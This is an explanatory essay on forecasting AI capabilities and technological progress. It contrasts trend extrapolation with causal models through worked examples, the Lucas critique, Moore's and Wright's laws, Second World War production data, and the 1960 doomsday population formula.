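# Trend analysis and causal analysis in forecasting AI capabilities and their effects

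## What a trend fit says and what a causal model says

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from a measured quantity that has grown steadily for years, such as the computing power used to train each new model or the best score on a set of tests. Researchers plot the quantity on a logarithmic scale, see that the points lie close to a straight line, and extend the line. Governments, investors and AI developers use the result to judge when systems with a given ability might exist. Many forecasters add a reason why the line should continue, such as more chips, more researchers, or AI systems that help with the research. A close fit is weaker evidence for that reason than readers may assume, and economists had worked out why long before such lines became common in AI.

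A trend fit is a curve through past values of a quantity, usually plotted against time. It contains no information about what produced those values. A causal model describes how the quantity would change if its drivers changed, such as spending on chips or the number of researchers. A forecaster can use it to work out a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if one driver had been different and the rest had followed from that. A trend fit alone isn't enough for this because its only input is the date.

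### Three uses of a trend

The least demanding use of a trend fit is to describe the past. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, report that the training compute of leading models (the number of arithmetic operations used to train them) has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. People can agree on that growth rate even if they disagree about whether it came from cheaper chips, bigger budgets or a fashion for large models.

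A forecaster can also extend the trend on the condition that its drivers keep behaving as they have. The calculation still has no causal term, but the condition is a claim about the drivers, and defending it requires arguing, for example, that budgets can keep rising. The trend fit is then separate from causal analysis only in the narrower sense that the forecaster doesn't need to know how much each driver contributes, only that the drivers together will continue as before.

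Other forecasts are for a world in which a driver changes or someone intervenes, such as one where chip spending stalls or a government caps the size of training runs. Sarma and colleagues want more of these forecasts, because a probability is of little use to decision-makers if it doesn't show how their own choices would change it. Trend analysis can't be cleanly separated from causal analysis here, because a forecaster who extends the old trend line is still using a causal model, one in which the changed driver has no effect.

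Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, similarly divide data analysis into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction. Only counterfactual prediction requires causal knowledge to answer the question, as opposed to posing it. In one of their examples, an earlier hospital stay may help to predict which patients with heart failure will die, but nobody would stop admitting patients in order to save lives. They also conclude that, outside experiments, no score computed from the data can measure how accurate a causal estimate is. A good record in prediction therefore does not show that a model's causal estimates are accurate. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that a well-founded causal effect may be of little use for predicting individual cases.

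Hernán and colleagues concede that the boundaries between their tasks are not always sharp. With trends, the boundary between the second use and the third is blurred. The drivers will probably behave as they did for a few months, but some of them will not over ten years, so a forecast that began as a plain extension becomes a forecast under changed conditions without anyone saying so.

### Two models that fit the same past

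Suppose a capability score has grown by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the score has roughly tripled each year. Training compute meanwhile grew fourfold a year, which is 0.602 orders of magnitude. Write S for the score, C for training compute and t for time in years, and suppose that

log₁₀ S = constant + a · log₁₀ C + b · t

The number a measures how strongly the score responds to compute. The number b is the yearly growth from everything else, such as algorithmic progress (better methods that let a model reach the same performance with less training compute). Since log₁₀ C rises by 0.602 a year, each year the score rises by 0.602a + b. The only constraint from the record is that this sum equals 0.5.

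In model A compute accounts for all of the growth, and in model B for half of it. Both fit every past data point exactly, and both give the same forecast as the trend alone for the next four years if compute keeps growing fourfold a year. Their forecasts differ if compute growth falls to twofold a year.

| | a | b | Four-year gain, compute still growing fourfold a year | Four-year gain, compute growing twofold a year |
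|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare trend | – | – | 100-fold | 100-fold |
| Model B | 0.415 | 0.25 | 100-fold | about 32-fold |
| Model A | 0.83 | 0 | 100-fold | 10-fold |

Twofold growth in compute is 0.301 orders of magnitude a year, half the earlier rate. In model A, the score's growth also halves, to 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, so the score rises by one order of magnitude in four years. In model B, compute's contribution falls from 0.25 to 0.125 while the other 0.25 continues. The total of 0.375 a year gives 1.5 orders of magnitude in four years, or about 32-fold growth. The equation gives the bare trend's answer when a is zero, but hardly anyone believes that a is zero for compute.

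The gain could also fall outside the range of 10-fold to 100-fold. For example, b might be −0.1 if gains became harder to find every year. Then a would have to be about 1 to fit the past, and the slowdown would leave a gain of about 6-fold.

Model B also assumes that the non-compute half continues unchanged after compute slows. But researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which also need compute. If compute for experiments slowed along with compute for training, b would shrink and model B's answer would move towards model A's. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes such a link in its forecast of a real measure, the length of task that AI agents can complete, which has grown at a steady rate alongside compute.

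### Collinear drivers and identification

Compute and time are collinear in this example, meaning they have moved together so closely that nobody can separate their effects using the data. More data of the same kind would not help, because another ten years of fourfold growth would add ten more points that both models fit.

Economists call this a problem of identification, which is whether the available data can distinguish one causal model from another that fits equally well. *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (Koopmans 1949) separates this problem from that of small samples by assuming unlimited observations. In its example, a market's price and quantity settle each week where a demand line crosses a supply line. Both lines shift for unobserved reasons, and the observer sees only the crossing points. Koopmans imagined a prankster who adds two-thirds of the true demand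 equation to one-third of the true supply equation and presents the sum as demand. Every observation that satisfies the true equations also satisfies the false one, so no amount of data would reveal the substitution. The difficulty here comes from two relations acting at once, rather than from two drivers growing in step as in the compute example, but in both cases the data can't distinguish between the competing causal models.

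Koopmans also showed how the two lines can be recovered. Suppose rainfall affects the supply of a crop but has no direct effect on demand. Changes in rainfall then shift the supply line while the demand line stays fixed, so the crossing points trace out demand. Tracing out supply requires something else, such as consumers' income, that shifts demand without affecting supply. Each step rests on an assumption from outside the data, such as that rain does not alter what buyers want, and the result is only as reliable as that assumption.

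For the capability score, the equivalent of rain would be anything that changes compute without changing the other causes of the score. A developer might train several models of different sizes in the same month by the same methods, and the differences between their scores would then give the value of a directly. A year of unusual compute growth would also help, but measurement error could hide its effect. If compute grew threefold in one year instead of fourfold, model A implies that the score would grow about 2.5-fold and model B about 2.8-fold. An error of a little over a tenth in measuring the score would be enough to hide that difference, whereas the two models' predictions differ by a factor of three over the four-year slowdown.

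### When the response itself changes

Even if researchers pinned down a and b, the two numbers might not survive the change whose effects they want to forecast. This is the point of the Lucas critique, after the American economist Robert Lucas. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), was writing about the large statistical models of national economies that governments had begun to use for comparing policies. In outline, such a model has the form

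y(next period) = F(y, x, θ, random shocks)

where y is the state of the economy, x stands for policy and other outside influences, and θ is a list of numbers that economists estimate from past data. To test a policy, the economist puts in a different x and leaves θ as it was. Lucas objected that θ summarises how firms and households make decisions, and that they decide partly by what they expect policy to be. A new policy brings new expectations, and these bring a new θ.

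The best-known case is the trade-off between inflation and output. In Lucas's version, a seller who sees the price of his product rise cannot tell at once whether demand for it has grown or whether all prices are going up. He produces more to the extent that he suspects the former. Output therefore rises above normal only when inflation exceeds what people expected:

output = normal output + k · (inflation − expected inflation)

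As long as average inflation stays about the same, expected inflation is roughly constant, and an economist who plots output against inflation finds a stable upward slope. The slope is a sound description of the data and a useful forecasting tool while the policy lasts. But a government that permanently raises inflation to get the extra output the slope predicts makes no lasting gain, because expected inflation rises by the same amount and the bracketed difference between actual and expected inflation returns to zero.

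Lucas also illustrated how large the errors can be. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of investment tax credits by assuming every change in the credit was permanent. Governments often intend such credits to be temporary, and firms that know this hurry to invest before the credit ends. For a credit that typically lasts one year and is then unavailable for five, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as Hall and Jorgenson's method gives, though he thought more realistic delays would lower the ratio.

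Lucas praised the fitted models' short-term forecasting record, but argued that what produces it is "unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation". He thought economists could hope to estimate how behaviour will adjust to a policy if it follows a stable rule that people know and understand. His critique applies only to the extent that the drivers of a trend are people's decisions, as many are in AI. If a government capped training compute, developers would probably move money and staff into better methods. Model B would then be wrong about the effects of the cap, even if it had been exactly right about the past, because its value of b from the years before the cap would be too low.

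### Choices inside a plain fit

A forecaster who only extends a trend line still has to make decisions, such as what to measure and which models to include. Sarma and colleagues point out that it is unclear how the things researchers can measure, such as test scores, relate to the general ability that interests most readers, and that developers may tune their models to a test once it becomes a target. The choice of models matters because the trend among record-holders is a different quantity from the trend across all released models.

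The choice of period can matter more than either. Suppose the score grew by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year over six years, but by 0.7 a year over the last two. The forecast for the next four years is then 100-fold growth using the full record and about 630-fold using the last two years. A forecaster who prefers the recent years because "something changed" is making a causal claim that may well be right but did not come from the fit.

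The shape of the curve is even harder to determine from the data. Suppose an S-shaped curve levels off at 200 times today's score, and an exponential has the same early growth. The two differ by at most half a percent up to today, so closeness of fit cannot show which is right. After four years, however, the exponential reaches 100 times today's score and the S-curve 67 times. After six years, they reach 1,000 and 167 times. Closeness of fit is also a poor guide to forecast accuracy more generally. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) cites six studies that together found little relation between accuracy and R², the usual measure of fit.

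### The case for extrapolation, and a little causal knowledge

Plain extrapolation has a good record against more elaborate methods. *The tourism forecasting competition* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2011) tested a range of methods on 366 monthly, 427 quarterly and 518 yearly series of tourism demand. Methods that used only a series' own past were more accurate than models with explanatory variables, and the naive forecast was hard to beat on the yearly data. Green and Armstrong reviewed 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods in 32 papers. The balance of evidence did not favour complexity in any of the papers, and in the 25 that gave figures, complexity raised forecast error by 27 percent on average. Their review is only limited evidence against causal models, because they call a method simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, however many variables it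 has. A causal model with three plain relationships therefore counts as simple, while an opaque extrapolation does not.

Causal models should often lose such contests. They need forecasts of their drivers, which can be harder to make than a forecast of the outcome itself. Each extra parameter to estimate also adds error. When the drivers continue as before, even a correct causal model has no advantage over a trend fit. In that case, models A and B and the bare trend all give 100-fold. Contests on ordinary economic series probably consist largely of such cases, so they provide little evidence of how the methods would compare after a deliberate intervention.

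In *Causal Forces*, Armstrong and Collopy (1993) combined the two approaches by adding to an extrapolation only the direction in which causes are expected to push the series. They distinguished five kinds of force. Growth forces push a series up regardless of its recent trend, as a firm's marketing does for its sales, and decay forces push it down. Supporting forces reinforce the current trend in either direction. Opposing forces push against it, as when managers keep inventories from piling up or running out. Regressing forces pull a series back towards an average.

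The test used 126 annual economic and demographic series from an earlier forecasting contest, with the last six years of each held back. Each author independently classified the causal forces in every series, and one did so twice, about three months apart. They dropped 22 series whose forces they could not identify, leaving 104. Their forecasting program used 99 rules to combine four standard extrapolations, and 23 of the rules depended on the causal forces. They ran it with and without information about those forces. The information reduced the median error from 2.98 to 2.85 percent one year ahead (a reduction of about 4 percent) and from 14.26 to 12.53 percent six years ahead (about 12 percent). All of the six-year gain came from the 79 series whose forces were clear. In the other 25, specifying a force slightly increased the six-year median error.

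In a second test, Armstrong and Collopy compared Holt's exponential smoothing, a standard method that extends the recent trend, with a "random walk" forecast, which repeats the latest value. In the 84 series where the trend agreed with the causal forces, extending it roughly halved the error. In the 20 series where the trend ran against those forces, the random walk did better. Its median error was 18 percent lower one year ahead (6.8 percent against 8.3) and 40 percent lower six years ahead (11.9 percent against 19.9). They then tested the rule of ignoring trends that run against their causal forces on four new data sets, which covered Chinese epidemics, product sales, US Navy personnel, and assorted economic and demographic series. Errors were about 17 percent lower over 943 short-range forecasts and 43 percent lower over 723 long-range ones.

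The result deserves some caution. Twenty series is a small number, and on another of the study's measures, an average of error ratios, extending the trend was slightly more accurate at six years. The Navy supplied 688 of the 943 short-range forecasts. The researchers had no information on the forces affecting those trends, so they counted them all as contrary, though the rule also improved accuracy in each of the other three data sets. The classifiers worked years after the original series had ended, so hindsight could have helped them. Contrary trends made up only about a fifth of the economic cases, so the overall gain on such data was less than 4 percent at short range and almost 9 percent at long range.

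Extending a recent trend in whichever direction it points assumes supporting forces, meaning causes that push the series further in that direction. None of the study's 79 series with clear forces was of that type. The standard method therefore contains a causal assumption, which did no harm in most series only because growth forces and rising trends happened to point the same way.

Specifying the direction of a causal force takes little effort, and it improved the forecasts in these tests. But it would not have helped with the capability score. Compute and better methods both push the score upwards, so a forecaster using Armstrong and Collopy's scheme would classify the score under growth, find no conflict with the trend, and extend the line to 100-fold. Models A and B have the same direction for every force and differ only in the size of each.

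## Moore's law and Wright's law: two curves that fit the same falling costs

Models A and B are hypothetical, but the same problem arises with the falling cost of manufactured goods. Two formulas fit the cost record about equally well. Researchers have data on dozens of products and on one episode, the Second World War, that came close to an experiment.

Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, proposed the older formula in 1936. He conjectured that the cost of building a given model of airplane falls as a power of the number built so far. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. As Moore, in *Understanding Moore's Law*, recalls, people came to attach his name to nearly any exponential change in technology. Researchers who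 study costs use it in this wide sense. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compare the two laws in these forms:

Moore's law: C = B · e^(−mt)

Wright's law: C = B · X^(−w)

C is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t is time in years, and X is cumulative production, the number of units made to date. B is a constant that has a different value in each law, and m and w measure how fast cost falls. Under Wright's law, each doubling of X multiplies cost by 2^(−w), so a technology whose cost falls 20 percent per doubling has w = 0.322. Planners still use Wright's law; for example, *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to the magnets and lasers of future fusion plants.

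Moore's law in this form is only a trend fit, and so is the formula for Wright's law, which has production on the horizontal axis in place of time. Many people read Wright's law as a causal model in which workers and engineers learn by making things. That reading requires the added claim that making more units would lower the cost.

### Sahal's equivalence

The researcher Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws become one if production grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative production is X = X₀ · e^(gt), where X₀ is its starting value and g its growth rate. Putting this into Wright's law gives

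C = B · X₀^(−w) · e^(−wgt)

The first two factors are constants, so this is Moore's law with m = wg. Both laws fit a cost record from such a period equally well, no matter how long the record is.

If cumulative production of the technology with the 20 percent learning rate doubles every year, both laws give a 20 percent fall in cost each year. If the doublings slow to one every two years, Moore's law still gives 20 percent a year. Under Wright's law the 20 percent fall now takes two years, and since the square root of 0.8 is 0.894, cost falls about 10.6 percent a year. After ten years at this slower pace, cost is 11 percent of its starting level under Moore's law and 33 percent under Wright's.

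The difference matters most to a government deciding whether to subsidise production. Suppose manufacturers have made 10,000 units, the next one costs $100, and a rival product sells for $33. Under Wright's law, the new technology's cost falls to its rival's price after cumulative production doubles five more times, which means making 310,000 more units. Subsidising the gap on each unit would cost about $3.8 million, after which no further subsidy would be needed. The government can also reach that point sooner by buying faster.

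Under Moore's law, the technology's cost falls to $33 in five years whether or not anyone subsidises it. A government should therefore wait, because buying the 310,000 units now at $100 each would cost about $21 million more than buying them then and wouldn't make the cost fall any faster. But if Wright's law is correct, the cost falls only as more units are produced, so it won't fall if everyone waits.

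### What forecasting contests could settle

Nagy and colleagues tested the laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy sources, using 10 to 39 years of annual data for each. They used hindcasting, which meant choosing a past year, fitting each formula only to the data before it, and comparing the forecasts with what happened later. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Moore's law did slightly worse at long horizons, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

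One of the six formulas tested had cost fall with both time and cumulative production, much like the equation for the capability score. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. They took this as a sign that learning is hard to separate from outside sources of progress.

The two laws forecast almost equally well because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. If Sahal was right, the w measured from each technology's production record should equal m divided by g, and the 62 technologies did lie close to that line. Telling the laws apart would take enough cases in which production had not grown exponentially, and the database didn't contain them. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence about causes. The comparison also slightly favored Wright's law, because its forecasts used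 production figures for the later years, which a real forecaster would have had to predict.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) showed in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, using data on 51 technologies, that cumulative production grows smoothly even when yearly production is erratic. For beer, the standard deviation of the yearly growth rate was about 9 percentage points for production but less than 2 for cumulative production. If output has long grown by 10 percent a year, past production is about ten times the current year's output. Halving that year's output would then leave cumulative production less than 5 percent lower than it would have been, and at a 20 percent learning rate the cost would be only 1.5 percent higher. In all 51 series, the typical unexplained change in cost from one year to the next was larger than that.

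Lafond and colleagues conclude that Moore's law is more convenient and just as good if business continues as usual, and that Wright's law can guide policy if experience causes costs to fall. They also cite evidence against this causal link. Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee found large improvements in technologies that had barely gone into production. In another study, Magee and colleagues found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience, measured by yearly patents, had not grown exponentially.

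For someone who only wants a forecast, the causes may not matter much. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift: each year the logarithm of cost changes by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. To forecast, they took the latest cost and extended the average change of the past five years. They made 6,391 such forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. According to their formula, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

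τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m, in this formula only, is the number of past yearly changes used. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from not knowing the true average change. With m = 5 the sum is 1.2 for one year ahead and 30 for ten years, so the typical error is five times as large. Using 16 past changes cuts the ten-year figure to about 16, and no amount of past data can bring it below 10.

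The observed errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula implied, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tended to be followed by another like it. Farmer and Lafond adjusted for this and applied the method to solar panels, whose price had fallen about 10 percent a year. They estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

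However, the check left out 13 of the original 66 technologies because they showed no significant improvement over the whole record. One was nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster early in a series wouldn't have known which technologies to drop. The forecast errors also don't show how far a large subsidy would move the cost from its trend.

### The Second World War as a natural experiment

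Another reason to distrust a good fit to Wright's law is that low costs can cause high production. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use a model by the economist William Nordhaus to explain the problem. In an extreme case, experience has no effect, and cost falls 10 percent a year because of progress elsewhere in the economy. Demand rises by 1 percent for each 1 percent fall in price, and by another 21 percent a year for unrelated reasons. Production and cumulative production then both grow 31 percent a year. An analyst who plots cost against cumulative production on logarithmic scales finds a slope of −0.10/0.31, or −0.32, which is a learning rate of 20 percent. The fit is perfect, but a subsidy based on it would not make costs fall any faster. These growth rates are similar to those for solar, where costs fell about 12 percent a year while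 cumulative production grew about 32 percent.

War production avoids much of this. The American armed forces ordered what they needed for the war, largely regardless of price, and orders rose steeply and then fell. For example, monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour needed for each car kept falling more or less continuously. Those hours form an approximately straight line when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic scales.

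Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three sets of data, partly from Ford's archives and a formerly classified handbook. For each they estimated

change in log cost = α + β · change in log cumulative production

where α is the progress that comes with the passing of time and β the effect of experience. They then divided α by the average rate at which cost fell, which gives the share that belongs to the time trend. Experience accounts for the rest.

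| Data | Series used | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production | Share from experience | Share from time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit: aircraft, ships, vehicles | 152 | 14% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs early and late in the war | 523 | 4% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices, by branch of the War Department | 7 | 7% | 46% | 54% |

Experience and the time trend thus mattered about equally, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. Suppose the technology with one doubling a year slowed to one doubling every two years. Its costs would then fall 10.6 percent a year under Wright's law and still fall 20 percent a year under Moore's. With an even split between the two, they would fall about 15 percent a year. A subsidy would therefore lower costs, but by less than the simple experience curve suggests.

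The even split is less certain than the direction of the effect. In the labour data, adding a time trend barely changed most products' experience coefficients, whereas in Nordhaus's data it had sometimes changed such coefficients more than tenfold. This stability is what one would expect if the war had broken the link between time and experience. But the war broke it only partly, and the correlations between the two were still 0.59 to 0.86. When the researchers analysed the levels of labour hours instead of monthly changes, the time trend shrank from 2.2 percent a month to 0.4 percent. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappeared once each branch had its own time trend, although the uncertainty was large because there were only seven series.

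The two terms are also hard to interpret. The experience term may include the effects of research and new machinery that grew along with output. An earlier study of the Liberty cargo ships, by the economist Peter Thompson, found that most of the gain in labour productivity came from more capital equipment rather than practice. The time trend of 2.2 percent a month amounts to over 20 percent a year, and it's hard to believe that so much progress would have happened without the war. Mobilisation as a whole probably caused some of the progress that the analysis attributes to the passage of time. If so, the demand shock had a larger effect than the experience term shows, though a subsidy for a single product might not reproduce it.

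### The effort behind Moore's law

Neither formula includes the number of researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares that number with the trend in computer chips. It treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. By the time of the study, doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate was about the same, each researcher's contribution to it had fallen to roughly an eighteenth of what it had been.

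*Must-Read*, on the economics site Equitable Growth, objected to treating exponential growth as the natural baseline. After 25 doublings a chip is some 33 million times as dense as it was at the start, so the next doubling adds 33 million times as many components as the first did. It is hardly surprising that this takes many more researchers, and measured by components added, each of them achieves vastly more than a researcher did in 1970. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder", but what matters for forecasting is that the line stayed straight while the number of researchers, one of its drivers, grew enormously.

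How chips would have developed with a constant number of researchers is a separate question, and the 18-fold figure doesn't answer it. Suppose there were 25 doublings in 50 years, that productivity fell 18-fold, and that progress is proportional to the number of researchers. If productivity fell simply with the passing of time, a constant workforce would have managed about 8 doublings, and chips would be roughly 300 times as dense as at the start. If it fell because each doubling used up the easier ideas, slower progress would also have preserved more of them. The same workforce would then have managed nearly 12 doublings, for a roughly 3,400-fold increase. Both accounts fit the actual history of density and research effort exactly. (If the researchers themselves ran on faster chips, their effort would grow with the trend, and the calculation would change again.)

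The trend itself may have been part of the reason companies kept adding researchers. *1965*, by the Computer History Museum, describes Moore's forecast as a self-fulfilling prophecy that challenged engineers to keep up with it. Moore came to a similar view. Paul van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him describing the forecast as something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

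According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, American chip companies began a national technology roadmap in 1992, other countries joined in 1998, and the international version lasted until 2016. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) describes how hundreds of scientists and engineers worked out the technologies that chip making would need over the next 15 years. Such a roadmap can make a forecast come true because a new generation of chips needs new materials, optics and machines at the same time, so a supplier that expects the others to be ready by a certain date has good reason to be ready too. As in Lucas's critique, the expectations of the people involved help produce the data.

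Moore's law was at most partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. The trend was more than 25 years old when the first national roadmap appeared, so the roadmap cannot have caused its early decades, although Moore's informal target may have helped. Moore also changed the target in 1975, so the forecast was following the industry as well as leading it. Nagy and colleagues found exponential falls in cost even for products as ordinary as beer, so costs can fall this way without an industry organised around the trend.

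Rising research effort is also a reason to expect Moore's line to bend. *Eroom's law strikes again*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, argues that such growth in research spending was unsustainable and must have played a large part in the slowdown of computing power. A forecaster who extended the line in 1975 did well for decades without knowing that its steadiness depended on companies hiring ever more researchers, which the density figures did not show.

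## A population curve that predicted infinity in November 2026

Moore's line stayed straight because companies kept hiring researchers. World population did not follow a straight line even on a logarithmic scale, because over two thousand years its doublings tended to come faster and faster. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula for this growth in the journal *Science*:

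N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people alive and t is the calendar year. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero, so N goes to infinity. The .87 corresponds to 13 November, which was a Friday in 2026.

The three researchers estimated the numbers in the formula from 24 published figures for world population, dating from the time of Christ to 1958. The figures typically deviated from the curve by about 7 percent. The researchers gave the final date a margin of five and a half years either way, so naming the day was a joke. It is less clear how much of the rest was a joke. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character about the paper.

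### Growth that rises with the square of population

Under exponential growth, a population grows by the same percentage every year. In crowded animal populations the percentage usually falls, because the animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming the limits that nature sets. They let the growth rate rise with some power of population and estimated the power from the data. It came out very close to one, which gives

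dN/dt = a · N²

One factor of N appears because more people have more children, and the other because a larger population raises the growth rate per person. The equation implies that 1/N falls by the same amount, a, every year, so it reaches zero on a definite date, when N becomes infinite.

The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner used a = 5.0 × 10⁻¹² and the 1972 population of 3.73 billion. This makes 1/N equal to 2.68 × 10⁻¹⁰, which takes 54 years to reach zero, again giving 2026. Each doubling of the population halves 1/N, so it uses up half of the remaining time. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next three doublings would take about 33, 17 and 8 years.

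### How the forecast fared

| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |

An error of 13 percent after 40 years is good for a population forecast. The biologist Robert Wyman describes how the demographers Frank Notestein and Kingsley Davis projected in the mid-1940s what the world's population would be in 2000. It grew three and a half times as fast as they projected. In 1947 the US Census Bureau published a range of projections for the US population, and within three years the actual figure was above the top of the range.

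The date at which the curve failed depends on whether one compares it with population or with the growth rate. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, actual population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to doomsday, while MacEachern, quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, puts the crossing at around 1993. But the growth rate peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s, and by the mid-1970s it was below the rate that the formula implied. Population was by then more than a tenth above the curve, and the curve took almost 20 years to catch up. Anyone who checked only population would have kept finding the forecast accurate for most of that time.

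The curve failed because fertility fell. The formula contains only the net growth rate, which is births minus deaths. Growth sped up in the twentieth century mainly because death rates fell, especially among children. Death rates cannot fall below zero, so continued acceleration would eventually have required higher birth rates. By 2007 the formula implied growth of 5 percent a year, which takes 50 births per thousand people even if nobody dies, and few countries have ever had a birth rate that high. The global birth rate actually fell to slightly less than half its 1960 level. On 13 November 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people, and the United Nations expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

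Demographers had objected from the start. One objection, The Week recounts, was that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop. The formula's doubling time drops below nine months in the spring of 2025, when it gives about 120 billion people. The curve therefore had to fail by then, but the objection gives no reason to expect failure in the 1990s. The demographer Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that events would show the forecast to be unreliable in record time. He was right that it was unreliable, but population stayed at or above the curve for another three decades.

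Von Foerster and his colleagues answered their critics in several letters, including a 1962 reply about "projections" and "forecasts" (listed by Umpleby in *Papers on World Population*). Demographers use "projection" for numbers that follow from assumed birth and death rates, without claiming that those rates will hold. The 1960 paper can be read as a projection in this sense. It ended by calling for society to control its own growth by cutting the birth rate to about half. The birth rate did halve, though without the central control mechanism the paper imagined, but population is still growing because death rates fell too.

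### Kremer's mechanism

The 1960 paper attributed the curve to cooperation but didn't explain how cooperation raised the growth rate. The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model, more people have more ideas, because each person has a small chance of inventing something that everyone else can use. Better technology in turn supports more people, because in a poor farming society families grow when output rises, until income per person falls back to subsistence.

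With A for the level of technology, L for population and a fixed amount of land, the model is

output = A · L^α

growth rate of A = g · L

where α is less than one because extra workers on the same land add less and less. If income per person always returns to subsistence, population is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Suppose α is two-thirds. Then a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people. Since technology grows at the rate gL, population grows at the rate 3gL, and growth proportional to L is von Foerster's equation again.

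Kremer tested the model in two ways. He first plotted the growth rate of world population against its size from a million years ago to 1990. The growth rate rose roughly in proportion to size until the 1960s. This agrees with the model, but it is largely the same pattern that von Foerster had fitted, so it isn't evidence for Kremer's mechanism over another that produces the same curve.

The second test used evidence from outside the curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas split the world's population into groups that had little or no contact for about ten thousand years. The model implies that groups with more land should have advanced faster, because they could start with more people. By Kremer's figures for 1500, the Old World of Europe, Asia and Africa had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. Tasmania's density may have been no lower than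 Australia's, but its technology was simpler. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, between Australia and Tasmania, died out a few thousand years after the sea isolated them.

The ranking is striking, but it covers only five places, and land area is correlated with other possible causes. The Old World also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, which the geographer Jared Diamond later proposed as the main reason for its lead. Both explanations predict the same ranking.

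Kremer's model improves on the formula by separating the effect of population on ideas from the effect of ideas on population, which shows where the feedback could fail. Kremer added the possibility that richer families have fewer children, and in that version population growth rises with income at first and later falls. After 1960, people kept having ideas, but those ideas raised incomes instead of speeding up population growth.

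### From population to world output

In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) writes that a coming "singularity" was cancelled that year, and suggests that AI could bring it back by turning money into researchers. Economic output is the natural quantity to study under this hypothesis, because a society that no longer turns extra output into children can still invest it in machines, education and research.

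In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy fitted a curve like von Foerster's to estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces) from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his fit, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. He also added random shocks at every moment to simulate a range of possible paths, half of which reached infinity by 2047.

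Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, not as a literal forecast of infinite output. He also showed that adding the depletion of natural resources to such a model can make output collapse instead. The model's predictions from earlier data were too low for growth during the Industrial Revolution and too high for growth since about 1970. Independent random shocks should not push growth in one direction for decades, so these long runs of error suggest that the model leaves out some lasting cause.

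In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel made two objections to this line of work. The first is that the figures for the distant past are mostly guesses. The second is that, even taken at face value, they do not clearly show growth accelerating smoothly through the farming era. They are also compatible with long periods of roughly steady growth separated by a few jumps, such as the arrival of farming and the Industrial Revolution. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled growth this way in 2000, as a series of exponentials.

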